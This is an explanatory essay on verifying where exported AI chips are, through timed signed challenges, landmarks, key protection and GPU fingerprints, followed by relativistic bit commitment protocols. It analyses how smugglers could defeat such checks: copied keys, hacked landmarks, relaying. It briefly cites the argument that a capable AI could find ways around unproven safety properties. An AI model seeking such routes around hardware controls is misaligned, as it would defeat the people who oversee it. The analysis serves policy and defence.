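Published cost estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. IAPS's 2024 proposal estimates that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It assumes at most several dozen landmarks, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, installing 40 landmarks and running them for three years would cost $300,000 to $900,000.

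Avellar and Grunewald estimate less than $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They credit this to Brass and Aarne, whose 2024 proposal contains the smaller estimate. The larger estimate matches one from IAPS, reported in Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. So the later estimate is based on more landmarks and a much higher price for each. AI Frontiers also mentions research in which fewer than 500 landmarks gave good accuracy worldwide, but a verifier concerned only with the borders of a few countries could use fewer.

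Even the highest figure is small for a major chip maker, and Avellar and Grunewald agree. The cost of the landmarks therefore doesn't seem a good reason to reject the scheme. Investigating chips that fail the check could cost more, and BIS is short of staff and money. The administration has requested $450 million for the whole agency in 2027.

### From a prototype to Nvidia's software

Researchers have tried a simple version on Nvidia's H100, a GPU for data centres. Transformer reports that the demonstration used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, so a verifier could probably rent much of the network instead of building it. The verifier would then have to trust the cloud company about where its servers are. The trial showed that an existing chip can sign timed challenges, but Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary, and it provides little evidence of how well the check would work against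 an owner trying to beat it.

Nvidia introduced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025, and at first customers could choose whether to use it. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia confirmed that it was developing a location feature that uses the delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers, due to appear first on its Blackwell chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the current system as a combination of delay measurements and telemetry, which is data that the servers report about themselves. The telemetry may well be more detailed than the delay measurements, but an owner who can tamper with the server may be able to tamper with the telemetry too.

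On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software for "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer companies that rent out GPU capacity. It said that the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that smugglers took about that many into China in 2024 alone. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

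The announcement came a day before Huang was due to face questions in Congress. Bloomberg described it as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report of an earlier step in the same direction, in which cloud providers in the region had to join the monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. The new requirement has no public start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

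A rule for neoclouds covers buyers who sign contracts with Nvidia or its partners, but not a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and disappears. To cover shell companies too, every controlled chip would have to be on the list of chips that must check in, and only a government can require this of every manufacturer and buyer.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location verification for advanced AI chips that leave the country, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. Members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House a few days later, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

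According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would allow facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips, so it doesn't require timing checks. A company's statement is only as reliable as the company, and the Super Micro indictment shows how an inspection can go wrong. Signals from the chips are the strongest of the three options.

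The chip industry has opposed the bill from early on. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, and other trade groups called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a full technical review first. In March 2026 the association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have taken a different view in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had never put anything in writing, but that in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". This account rests on Foster's word, since Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm.

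The claim that these checks are "infeasible" is hard to defend now that Nvidia requires some customers to use a tool that does part of the job. Critics also objected to the 180 days that the bill as introduced gave companies, saying that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. But James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documents show the processors already contain the necessary key. If so, a firmware update might be enough, and IAPS estimated that the work could take as little as six months.

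It is fairer to object that the method is untested. IAPS's rough guess at the share of honest chips that would fail is still one of the few public figures on how the strict rule would perform. A trial with a few hundred GPUs at known addresses, some close to a border, would replace that guess with a measured rate and show how long the signature takes.

Foreign buyers may have other objections. Chinese authorities have questioned whether Nvidia's chips are secure, and Nvidia has replied that they contain no "kill switches" or back doors. Delay-based location checks require neither and reveal nothing about what a customer is computing. But according to Transformer, Nvidia worries that customers abroad may distrust any chip that responds to an American server, whatever the request, and buy from a Chinese competitor such as Huawei instead.

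The Chip Security Act may soon become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip measures to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that this was the last approval the measures needed to be included, and that the Chip Security Act is one of three. Another would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would probably make smuggled ones more valuable. Faisal says the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the Commerce Department may still be able to choose a method that doesn't involve timing. As of 4 December, Congress had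 not voted on the defence bill.

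## From a prompt reply to a located chip: the argument premise by premise

A regulator who relies on a location check has very little to go on: a signature and a time. Suppose a landmark in Singapore sends a challenge to a GPU registered in Kuala Lumpur, and a valid reply arrives 8 milliseconds later. In that time light could travel 1,200 kilometres and back, and the nearest part of Hainan is 1,970 kilometres from Singapore. To conclude that the GPU isn't in China, the regulator needs six premises:

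1. No signal travels faster than light.
2. The landmark measured the round-trip time correctly.
3. The landmark really is in Singapore.
4. The reply depended on a challenge that nobody could have predicted.
5. Nobody could have produced the signature without the key.
6. Only this GPU holds the key.

Together, the premises imply that this GPU was within 1,200 kilometres of Singapore at some point during those 8 milliseconds. Only the first premise is a law of physics. The table shows what supports each premise and what the regulator would still know if that premise alone were false.

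| Premise | Support | What remains if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Physical law | No limit on distance |
| Correct time | Engineering | A disc of the wrong size |
| Landmark's position | Records, and trust in whoever runs the landmark | A disc in the wrong place |
| Unpredictable challenge | Probability, and a good random number generator | No limit on distance, because the reply could have set out early |
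| Unforgeable signature | An unproved mathematical assumption | Some device was in the disc |
| Only this GPU holds the key | Engineering, the factory and the registry | Something able to use the key was in the disc |

The bottom row is the most that physics can establish for the regulator, even with a perfect landmark and an unbreakable signature. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends software that would let owners "prove" that a chip is not in China, but that word is accurate only if all six premises hold.

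### Clocks, landmarks and random numbers

Ordinary clocks are accurate enough for the timing. A cheap quartz clock might run fast or slow by 50 parts in a million, which over 8 milliseconds shifts the distance limit by 60 metres. Careless software could cause a larger error. If the landmark records the sending time a millisecond after the challenge has left, the GPU appears 150 kilometres closer. Recording the time too early only makes the disc larger.

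The landmark's recorded position doesn't have to be exact either. In the example, the disc stops 770 kilometres short of Hainan, so an error of a few hundred kilometres wouldn't change the conclusion. But an error of a few dozen kilometres could change it across the Taiwan Strait.

A landmark under hostile control is a bigger problem, because its controller can make it report any delay. Smuggled GPUs in China could then sign its challenges with their genuine keys, and a single hacked landmark could let every smuggled GPU registered nearby pass the location check.

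The regulator could require each chip to pass timing checks from two landmarks with different operators. For a chip in Kuala Lumpur, the second landmark might be in Jakarta, which is about 2,700 kilometres from Hainan and can therefore allow 18 milliseconds for the round trip. Jakarta is nearly 1,200 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the round trip would take about 12 milliseconds even over a straight fibre. The regulator would not have to trust one server, but some chips that really are in Kuala Lumpur would fail the second check.

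Who runs the landmarks also matters. Nvidia estimates location from delays to its own servers, but a company that sells chips has a reason not to look too hard for customers who divert them. *Tracking AI Chips* (Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University, September 2026) recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmarks, to avoid such conflicts of interest. It also recommends that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Audits and contracts would then support the premise about the landmark, which is reasonable, but a regulator should know that it is relying on them.

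The challenge is easier to secure. If it is a random 256-bit number, nobody will guess it. The weak point is the generator. An owner who could predict the landmark's numbers could have the GPU sign a few thousand of them in Kuala Lumpur, leave the signatures on a small computer there, and ship the GPU to China.

A broken signature scheme would be the most sweeping failure, since anyone could then answer for any chip.

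### When the key has a copy

The remaining premise is that only this GPU holds the key. For that to be true, the factory must have put a different key in each chip and kept no copy that anyone could steal. The registry must list each public key against the right chip, and the firmware must never release the private key. Finally, nobody can have read the key out of the silicon in a laboratory.

If any of these fails, the owner can put a copy of the key in a small computer in Kuala Lumpur and run the GPU in China. The landmark's measurement is still correct, but it now proves where the copy is rather than where the GPU is. The copy may even sign faster than the GPU would, which would make it appear closer to the landmark than a GPU in the same place.

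Sources disagree about how likely it is that someone could extract a chip's private key. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, describes the key as "unextractable". Tee and Happel reply, in effect, that Nvidia did not design its Confidential Compute security system to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Their warning about key extraction relies on research into reading or altering chips with focused ion beams and laser microscopes, and they don't report that anyone has done this to an Nvidia GPU. "Unextractable" is best read as meaning that no software command makes the chip reveal its key.

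Physically extracting a chip's key is less attractive than it sounds. The attack has to leave the GPU working, because the smuggler wants to use it in China while a device with the copied key responds from Malaysia. The attack also has to be repeated for every GPU, since each has its own key. If a laboratory could process one GPU a day, 10,000 GPUs would take it about 27 years. That pace is an assumption, but the total cost rises with each chip at any pace.

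Someone who found a flaw in the firmware could use it on every chip of that model. A stolen factory record of private keys would be worse still, because the thief wouldn't need to touch the chips. For large-scale smuggling, both seem more worrying than an attack with a microscope.

Engineers protect keys against physical attack in three main ways. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to get into. Tamper-evident hardware shows marks if someone has got in. Tamper-responsive hardware detects the attempt and erases the key, a step called zeroisation.

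Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon. The back needs protection because infrared light can pass through the silicon there, while layers of metal wiring cover the front. The article is about AMD's reprogrammable chips, so it doesn't show that AI GPUs will get the same protection.

Evidence of tampering is useful only if an inspector sees it. A remote check can miss a broken seal because the landmark checks signatures, and a copied key produces valid ones. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governments should aim for tamper-evident hardware, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does in nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can open. This standard seems sensible, but it requires the physical inspections that remote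 checks were supposed to make unnecessary.

Avellar and Grunewald propose return requests, which give an owner 24 to 48 hours to send in a particular GPU. These would work even if the keys had been copied, because the owner has to produce the chip itself. Suppose 20 of 1,000 registered GPUs are in China and someone answers for them using copied keys. If BIS requested 50 of the 1,000 at random, it would have about a 64% chance of picking at least one of the 20. If it requested 100, the chance would be about 88%. An owner could still evade the check, since two days are enough to fly a GPU back from China, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner might send a different chip with a false serial number.

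Tamper response suits a remote check better, since a chip that erases its key stops answering. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) combines "provable geolocation" from signal travel times, possibly using satellites, with sensors that disable the chip if someone opens the case. But the sensors need power, and a GPU in a crate has none unless the maker adds a battery. They can also go off by mistake, or someone could trigger them to wreck a competitor's machines.

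A later report by advocates of such hardware, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), still lists a tamper-evident enclosure among its future projects. For now, a regulator would rely on the protection already in the chips.

### A fingerprint in place of a key

Tee and Happel propose to do without the key. No two GPUs are exactly alike, and software can measure some of the differences. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the program records it over many rounds as a fingerprint.

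A single fixed fingerprint would be useless, because the owner could record and replay it. The program therefore takes a number, called a seed, which determines what takes part in each race and how long each participant waits before starting. The same GPU gives a different fingerprint for each seed. Before selling a GPU, the manufacturer would run the program on it with many secret seeds and store the fingerprints. A landmark would later send one of the seeds and compare the GPU's answer with the stored fingerprint.

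A test of this method used 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud service, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each GPU, for 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the stored record and the other two as the later check. The program picked the stored fingerprint closest to the new one. It identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time from the better match of two runs. In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

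These are good results for a first attempt, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for the two-run method has a lower bound of 98.5%. At that rate, a check of 100,000 GPUs would misidentify 1,500. A larger fleet also contains more chips with nearly identical fingerprints, and Tee and Happel expect to need more runs per chip to tell them apart. They have not yet established whether a fingerprint survives transport, a restart, a hot summer or years of wear.

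Timing is a harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and at the speed of light, a reply after that long shows only that the GPU is within 435,000 kilometres, which is farther than the Moon. The landmark would have to subtract the expected running time, and an owner who made the program run half a percent faster could then hide the distance from Singapore to Hainan. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and mention overclocking as one way to speed up the program. They don't say how much the running time normally varies, and any variation the landmark allows for would also help the owner hide distance.

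With that much slack, nobody needs to imitate the fingerprint, because a small computer in Kuala Lumpur could pass the seed to the real GPU in China and send back its answer. Using the key for the timing and the fingerprint for the identity doesn't help either. The computer in Kuala Lumpur could use a copied key to answer in 8 milliseconds, and the genuine fingerprint would follow from China a few seconds later. The fingerprint itself has to arrive within the time limit. That requires a program about a thousand times faster, which would have far fewer rounds to tell two GPUs apart. Nobody has yet shown that such a program would be accurate enough.

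A separate risk is that the owner learns to imitate the GPU. He can run the program on it as often as he likes, collecting seeds and answers until he can predict new ones. In 2010 Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues did this to similar schemes, using machine learning to predict the answers of several types of circuit that engineers had thought unclonable. Tee and Happel require their scheme to resist such prediction but have not tested whether it does. They suggest using many fingerprinting programs, some of which the verifier keeps secret until needed. The manufacturer would still have to run every program on each GPU before sale so that the verifier has stored answers to compare.

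The stored answers also take time to collect and need protecting. Running each of 1,000 seeds eight times would occupy a GPU for more than six hours, and at one check a day the seeds would run out in less than three years. Anyone who stole the list could answer for all the GPUs on it. A fingerprint is still a real improvement because it moves the secret from the owner's data centre, where the adversary is, to the verifier's database, but it does not remove the secret.

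### What a located chip does not show

Even if all six premises hold, the regulator knows only where one GPU was for a few milliseconds.

The location check doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent a GPU in Kuala Lumpur over the internet, and the GPU will pass every check because it is where its owner says it is. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), such remote access is now "a path of least resistance" for buyers the controls are meant to exclude. Congress was considering restrictions on it when the report appeared in February. Timing can't locate the customer, because an extra fifth of a second's delay in receiving instructions doesn't matter to someone training a model for weeks.

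Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, makes this point against the Chip Security Act. He writes that a GPU in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or be part of a cluster whose operator has ties to China. Avellar and Grunewald accept the distinction and treat a chip's location, user and use as three things to verify separately. To verify remote use, they propose auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, which they rate as less effective than the delay check is for location.

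A GPU also cannot answer when it is switched off. With monthly checks, it could spend most of the month in China and be flown back for each check, although few owners would want to keep moving racks of servers. Hourly checks would rule that out, but checks at any frequency would miss a GPU that is off for storage or shipping. A silent GPU may also simply have broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, 450 GPUs in a fleet of 100,000 would go silent each year for an innocent reason, and a smuggler could claim that his had broken too.

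Some chips have never been enrolled. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Feldgoise, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The people holding those chips have no reason to let them answer a landmark now. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed a little over ten smuggling schemes, and Feldgoise compares the rest to the underwater part of an iceberg, whose size nobody knows.

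Investigators find such chips by methods that don't require a chip to sign anything. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace probable routes into China, including purchases by universities. She also mapped the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA relied mainly on inspecting facilities it had been told about, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider everything it could find out about a country. A register of compliant GPUs could likewise falsely reassure a regulator who mistook it for a count of all GPUs.

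### Proof against anyone, or a lead for an inspector

People who write about these checks agree on the physics but disagree about how far the other premises can be relied on, and partly about what a check is for.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro take the most ambitious position. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they seek protection that would hold even against an AI far more capable than any human. They propose hardware that runs a program only if the program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys certain rules. Breaking the rules would then be "provably physically impossible", a guarantee they compare to the law that rules out travel faster than light.

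A location check is a good test of that comparison because it involves both kinds of guarantee. The speed limit applies to every signal, whoever built the equipment, so no adversary, however intelligent, can get a reply from Hainan to Singapore in 8 milliseconds. The hardware guarantee holds only while the actual chip behaves like the chip in the proof.

Critics say such schemes fail because of this gap between proof and device. They cite the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in its landing software. The proof didn't cover a defective transistor in the lander's computer or the landing itself. Similarly, someone could prove that a GPU's firmware never outputs the key, but the proof would treat each transistor as a switch that is either on or off. Even if the proof were correct, an attacker could get the key by using a laser microscope to detect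 differences in the light that transistors reflect.

Tegmark and Omohundro list formal models of tamper detection and provably reliable sensors among the problems still to solve, and they would like a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack. Supporters add that physicists understand matter at everyday energies very well, so engineers could design a chip simple enough to model completely. Critics answer that engineers' models are approximations, each made for a purpose, and that an attacker will look for whatever the model leaves out.

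AI has become much better at finding proofs since 2023, as Tegmark and Omohundro predicted. This makes it easier to prove things about a model of a chip, but somebody still has to show that the model is complete and that the factory built the chip as modelled. On present evidence the critics are right about the chips now in data centres, though it is an open question whether they are right about every future chip.

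CSET makes a much more modest case for timing checks, concluding that they would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, at a price that is "feasible but non-trivial". It also finds "significant shortcomings", which it thinks have had too little attention. Of the five types of method it compared, only timing checks and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did, although CSET would still use inspections to follow up leads. The simulations can't show how many smugglers a check would deter, which Feldgoise told Tavenner is "unknowable".

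CSET mostly has different adversaries in mind than Tegmark and Omohundro do. IAPS sorts adversaries into three classes: those that spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, such as an American technology company; those that will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, such as a shell company; and those that spend heavily and don't care who finds out, including hostile states. IAPS thinks only the third class calls for provably secure hardware or software. A shell company has to worry about a check that catches it one time in five, while a state may just accept the loss.

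The underlying disagreement is about how long a beatable check stays useful. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, some way to violate it exists, and a sufficiently capable AI may well find it. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro goes further and expects such systems to make regulation through legal liability obsolete. A lead is valuable because an indictment may follow, so export enforcement depends on liability. If AI soon makes firmware flaws easy to find, thousands of keys could leak and the checks would stop producing leads. Extracting keys physically should stay difficult for longer, because it takes a laboratory and time with each chip as well as knowledge.

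Campaigners on both sides of the Chip Security Act claim more than the evidence supports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backs the act, calls timing checks "secure and widely deployed". Nvidia's software runs on many GPUs, but its use by cooperative customers has not tested it against smugglers. Hoefer objects that an owner can route location signals through a proxy. This works against a check that looks up internet addresses, but a proxy only adds delay to a timed reply. His objection about remote users is much stronger, and better timing would not answer it.

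Part of the dispute can be tested by experiment. A government could pay independent laboratories to try to copy the keys from a few dozen current GPUs without disabling the GPUs, then publish the success rate and the cost per chip but not the method. If the cost came to a few hundred dollars, a timed signature would be weak evidence of where a valuable GPU was. If it came to more than the GPU is worth, smugglers would have to look for a cheaper workaround, such as exploiting a firmware flaw or renting a server.

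## Isolation by separation: relativistic bit commitment and proofs with several provers

A location check is meant to locate one particular device, so it fails if the owner can copy the key. The speed of light can also be used to show that an answer given in one place did not depend on a question asked in another, and copying and collusion cannot undermine that conclusion. Cryptographers have used this to build bit commitment, a digital version of a sealed envelope, and to prove that a puzzle has a solution without revealing it. Some of these protocols are unconditionally secure, unlike any position-verification protocol that runs on real clocks.

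### How long isolation lasts

Two parties a distance d apart cannot confer for a time d/c.

| Distance | Time before news can arrive |
|---|---|
| 60 metres | 0.2 microseconds |
| 1 kilometre | 3.3 microseconds |
| 131 kilometres (Geneva to Bern) | 437 microseconds |
| The Earth's diameter | 42 milliseconds |
| The Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds |

During this time the parties can still use plans, random numbers and entangled particles they shared beforehand. When the time is up, the verifier has to ask a new question to start another period of isolation.

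### A sealed envelope

Suppose Alice wants to prove that she can predict an election, but doesn't want to publish her prediction before the vote. She could write it down, lock it in a safe, give the safe to Bob and keep the key. Bob can't read the prediction until she hands over the key, and she can't change it in the meantime. Bit commitment is a digital version of this for a single bit, 0 or 1. It has to be hiding, meaning Bob learns nothing about the bit before Alice opens the commitment, and binding, meaning Alice can't open it as the other bit. Alice is the prover and Bob is the verifier.

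Sealed-bid auctions and electronic voting could use such commitments. Two people could also use one to toss a coin by telephone. Alice commits to a bit, Bob guesses it, and Alice opens the commitment to show whether he was right.

Bit commitment usually relies on a hash, as in Brands and Chaum's protocol, so it is secure only if computing power is limited. Without that limit, ordinary messages can't both hide the bit from Bob and bind Alice to it. If Bob can learn nothing about the bit from the messages, they must be consistent with both 0 and 1, so Alice can compute a valid opening for either.

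Quantum messages seemed to offer a solution. In a scheme that Bennett and Brassard described in 1984, Alice sends Bob a series of photons that encode random bits, using the upright basis to commit to 0 and the diagonal basis to commit to 1. Bob measures each photon in a basis he picks at random. To open the commitment, Alice announces the basis and the bits, and Bob checks the photons he measured in that basis. He can't discover the basis earlier, because random upright photons and random diagonal photons give the same statistics in every measurement. If Alice sends 20 upright photons and later claims they were diagonal, she has to guess his results, and she succeeds about once in 315 attempts.

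But Alice can cheat with entanglement, as Bennett and Brassard knew. She sends Bob one photon from each of 20 entangled pairs and keeps the others. When she opens the commitment, she picks a bit, measures her photons in the matching basis and gets exactly the results that Bob's check requires.

In 1993 researchers published a more elaborate protocol, which their colleagues accepted as secure for about two years. Mayers, in *Unconditionally secure quantum bit commitment is impossible*, and Lo and Chau, in *Is Quantum Bit Commitment Really Possible?*, then proved that no such protocol can work, because Alice can always cheat by using entanglement and delaying her measurement. If the commitment hides the bit, the particles Bob holds are in the same state for 0 as for 1. The two commitments then differ only in what Alice holds, and she can turn one into the other by operating on her part alone.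 If Bob's two states are only nearly identical, she still succeeds almost every time.

### Why two sites make a difference

Mayers thought that his proof also covered protocols based on relativity. He argued that no check on timing could expose Alice, because her cheating looks exactly like honest behaviour until she opens the commitment. In 1999, Kent reached the opposite conclusion in *Unconditionally Secure Bit Commitment*. The general attack requires Alice to apply her operation to everything she holds. If she has to act through two distant agents, and one must answer before a signal can arrive from the other, she has nowhere to carry out the operation in time.

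Relativity doesn't help if Alice and Bob have one laboratory each, because Bob can't be sure that Alice hasn't set up a secret second laboratory next to his. Kent therefore gives each of them two sites. For example, the government of Andorra could use its own offices and its embassy in Belize, and the government of Belize could use its own offices and its embassy in Andorra. Each pair of neighbouring sites exchanges messages under a strict time limit.

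The idea of splitting Alice in two is older. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson proposed a commitment scheme with two provers, isolated in metal cages that block radio signals. Kent objected that Bob had no reliable way to check that the cages worked. If the provers are at distant sites instead, Bob can reliably check their isolation with a clock.

Later work agrees with Kent about the theorem's scope. *Statistically-Secure Bit Commitment and Coin Flipping Protocols Based on Quantum Hardware Assumptions* (2026) limits the theorem to two parties in a non-relativistic setting, but avoids it in another way, by making assumptions about the parties' hardware.

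### The protocol in small numbers

*Practical relativistic bit commitment* (Lunghi, Kaniewski and colleagues, 2014) uses a simplified form of the 1988 scheme, with calculations on long strings of bits. *Arbitrarily long relativistic bit commitment* (Chakraborty, Chailloux and Leverrier, 2015) also allows other finite number systems, such as the remainders after division by a prime. If the prime is 101, then 95 + 20 = 14, because 115 leaves a remainder of 14.

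Alice and Bob each have an agent at both sites. Alice's agents have agreed on a secret random number, a = 37.

1. **Commit.** At site 1, Bob's agent sends a random number, b = 58. Alice's agent replies with a to commit to 0, or with a + b to commit to 1. She commits to 1, so the reply is 95.
2. **Open.** At site 2, Alice's other agent announces the bit, 1, and the secret number, 37. Bob's agent there must receive both before light could have brought b from site 1.
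3. **Check.** Bob's agents compare their records and find that 37 + 58 = 95, as it should be.

Before the opening, Bob has seen only the number 95. It could mean 0 with a secret number of 95, or 1 with a secret number of 37, and he has no reason to think one more likely than the other.

To open the commitment as 0 instead, Alice's agent at site 2 would have to announce 95 as the secret number. She knows that a is 37, but she can't calculate a + b without b, which Bob's agent revealed only at site 1. More generally, if she knew both the number that opens the commitment as 0 and the number that opens it as 1, she could subtract one from the other to get b, which would mean that information about b had travelled faster than light. A supercomputer wouldn't help, because b is random and nothing at site 2 depends on it. She can only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right.

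Entanglement complicates this argument because Alice's agent at site 2 might have two measurements, one that reveals the number for 0 and another that reveals the number for 1. Making one could spoil the other, so she might be able to open either bit without being able to work out b. Lunghi and colleagues dealt with this by treating the cheating as a game in which one agent receives b, the other receives the bit she has to open, and their answers must combine correctly. If the strings are only one bit long, this is the game from the Bell tests, which entangled players can win about 85% of the time.

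Longer strings remove almost all of the advantage. Write p₀ and p₁ for Alice's chances of successfully opening the commitment as 0 and as 1, after the same commitment. An honest Alice has a total of 1, because she can certainly open one bit and not the other. For strings of n bits, Lunghi and colleagues proved that

p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1 + √2 × 2^(−n/2),

however much entanglement the agents share. With the 512-bit strings they used, the excess over 1 is about 10⁻⁷⁷.

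### Keeping the envelope sealed for longer

This protocol binds Alice only until news of b could reach site 2, a period of less than 42 milliseconds for any two sites on Earth. To extend the commitment, her agent at site 2 can commit to the secret number instead of revealing it.

Suppose Bob's agent at site 2 sends a new random number, 12. Alice's agent there multiplies the old secret, 37, by 12 to get 444, which leaves a remainder of 40 when divided by 101. She adds a second secret, 64, which both of Alice's agents know, and replies with the remainder of the sum, 3. The first secret is still hidden, and the next round takes place back at site 1. If Alice wants to open the commitment there, her agent announces the bit and 64. Bob subtracts 64 from 3 to get 40 modulo 101, finds that 37 is the only secret that gives 40 when multiplied by 12, and uses it to check the original reply as before.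 To open the commitment as 0, Alice's agent would have to announce 75 instead of 64, but she can't calculate 75 without the 12, which has not yet had time to arrive from site 2.

The agents can continue this way, with each round hiding the secret used in the previous one. If they stop, Alice is no longer bound, though Bob still can't read the bit. Lunghi and colleagues therefore point out that such commitments suit auctions, votes and contract signing, which end at a known time, but not tasks whose security has to last forever.

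The main difficulty was adding more rounds. Kent's first protocol needed exponentially more communication over time. For sites a tenth of a light-second apart, he estimated that the fastest links of 1999 could manage about ten rounds. Kent's 2005 protocol kept the communication rate constant, but according to Lunghi and colleagues, its security argument did not give the specific numbers an engineer needs. Their own proof did, but each additional round replaced the bound on the probability of cheating with its square root, which is larger. The bound rose from 2⁻⁵¹² with two rounds to 2⁻³², or about one in four billion, with six.

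Chakraborty and colleagues then proved that the cheating probability grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. Serge Fehr and Max Fillinger independently found a similar result. Chakraborty and colleagues calculated that two sites 100 kilometres apart, exchanging 340-bit messages, could keep a commitment going for about 30 years.

### From milliseconds to a day

The first experiments, in 2013, used quantum messages and followed an idea from Kent's *Unconditionally Secure Bit Commitment by Transmitting Measurement Outcomes* (2011). Bob sends Alice a series of photons, and she measures all of them in the upright basis to commit to 0 or in the diagonal basis to commit to 1. She sends the results to two distant agents, who later open the commitment. Measuring in one basis leaves her without the results she would need to open the other bit. *Experimental bit commitment based on quantum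 communication and special relativity* (2013) reports a 15-millisecond commitment with agents in Geneva and Singapore. *Experimental unconditionally secure bit commitment* (2013) describes a parallel experiment by another team.

Lunghi and colleagues needed only ordinary messages. They put agents at the universities of Geneva and Bern and started a new round every 400 microseconds. Each exchange took 6.1 microseconds, which left about 31 microseconds before news of the previous round could arrive. Six rounds sustained the commitment for 2 milliseconds.

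*24-Hour Relativistic Bit Commitment* (Verbanis, Martin and colleagues, 2016) extended this to a full day with sites only 7 kilometres apart, in or near Geneva. Alice's agents had to answer within 3 microseconds, so they could be at most 450 metres from Bob's. The commitment took 5 billion rounds and 162 gigabytes of data, and checking the result afterwards took three days on an ordinary computer. The bound on cheating was 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

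| Sites | Distance | How long the commitment lasted | Does the proof cover entangled cheats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva and Singapore | About 9,400 km | 15 ms | Yes |
| Geneva and Bern, two rounds | 131 km | 0.4 ms | Yes |
| Geneva and Bern, six rounds | 131 km | 2 ms | No |
| In and near Geneva | 7 km | 24 hours | No |

A long commitment needs fewer rounds, and therefore less data, when the agents are farther apart. Verbanis and colleagues estimate that a year-long commitment would take 59 terabytes at 7 kilometres but 81 gigabytes at 10,000 kilometres. At the longer distance, Alice's agents could be anywhere within a large part of a continent.

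The last column of the table matters to anyone who wants unconditional security. Kent conjectured in 2005 that his long commitments were also safe against quantum attacks, and Chakraborty and colleagues called quantum security the most pressing open question about their own. The 2024 survey *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* still describes arbitrarily long commitments as secure against classical attacks. So the day-long commitment currently has only bounded-resource security, which assumes that the cheats share no entanglement. This is a gap in the proofs, whereas every position-verification protocol that runs on real clocks has a known attack.

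### Proving that a map can be coloured

Separate questioning can also expose a false claim about a puzzle. Suppose a prover claims she can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. She could show the verifier her colouring, but he would then know it too. A zero-knowledge proof convinces him that the claim is true without helping him find a colouring.

Map colouring is a useful example because a solution is easy to check but can be very hard to find. It is also NP-complete, which means that any puzzle with an easily checked solution can be translated into a colouring puzzle. The "map" can be any network of points and links, and linked points must have different colours.

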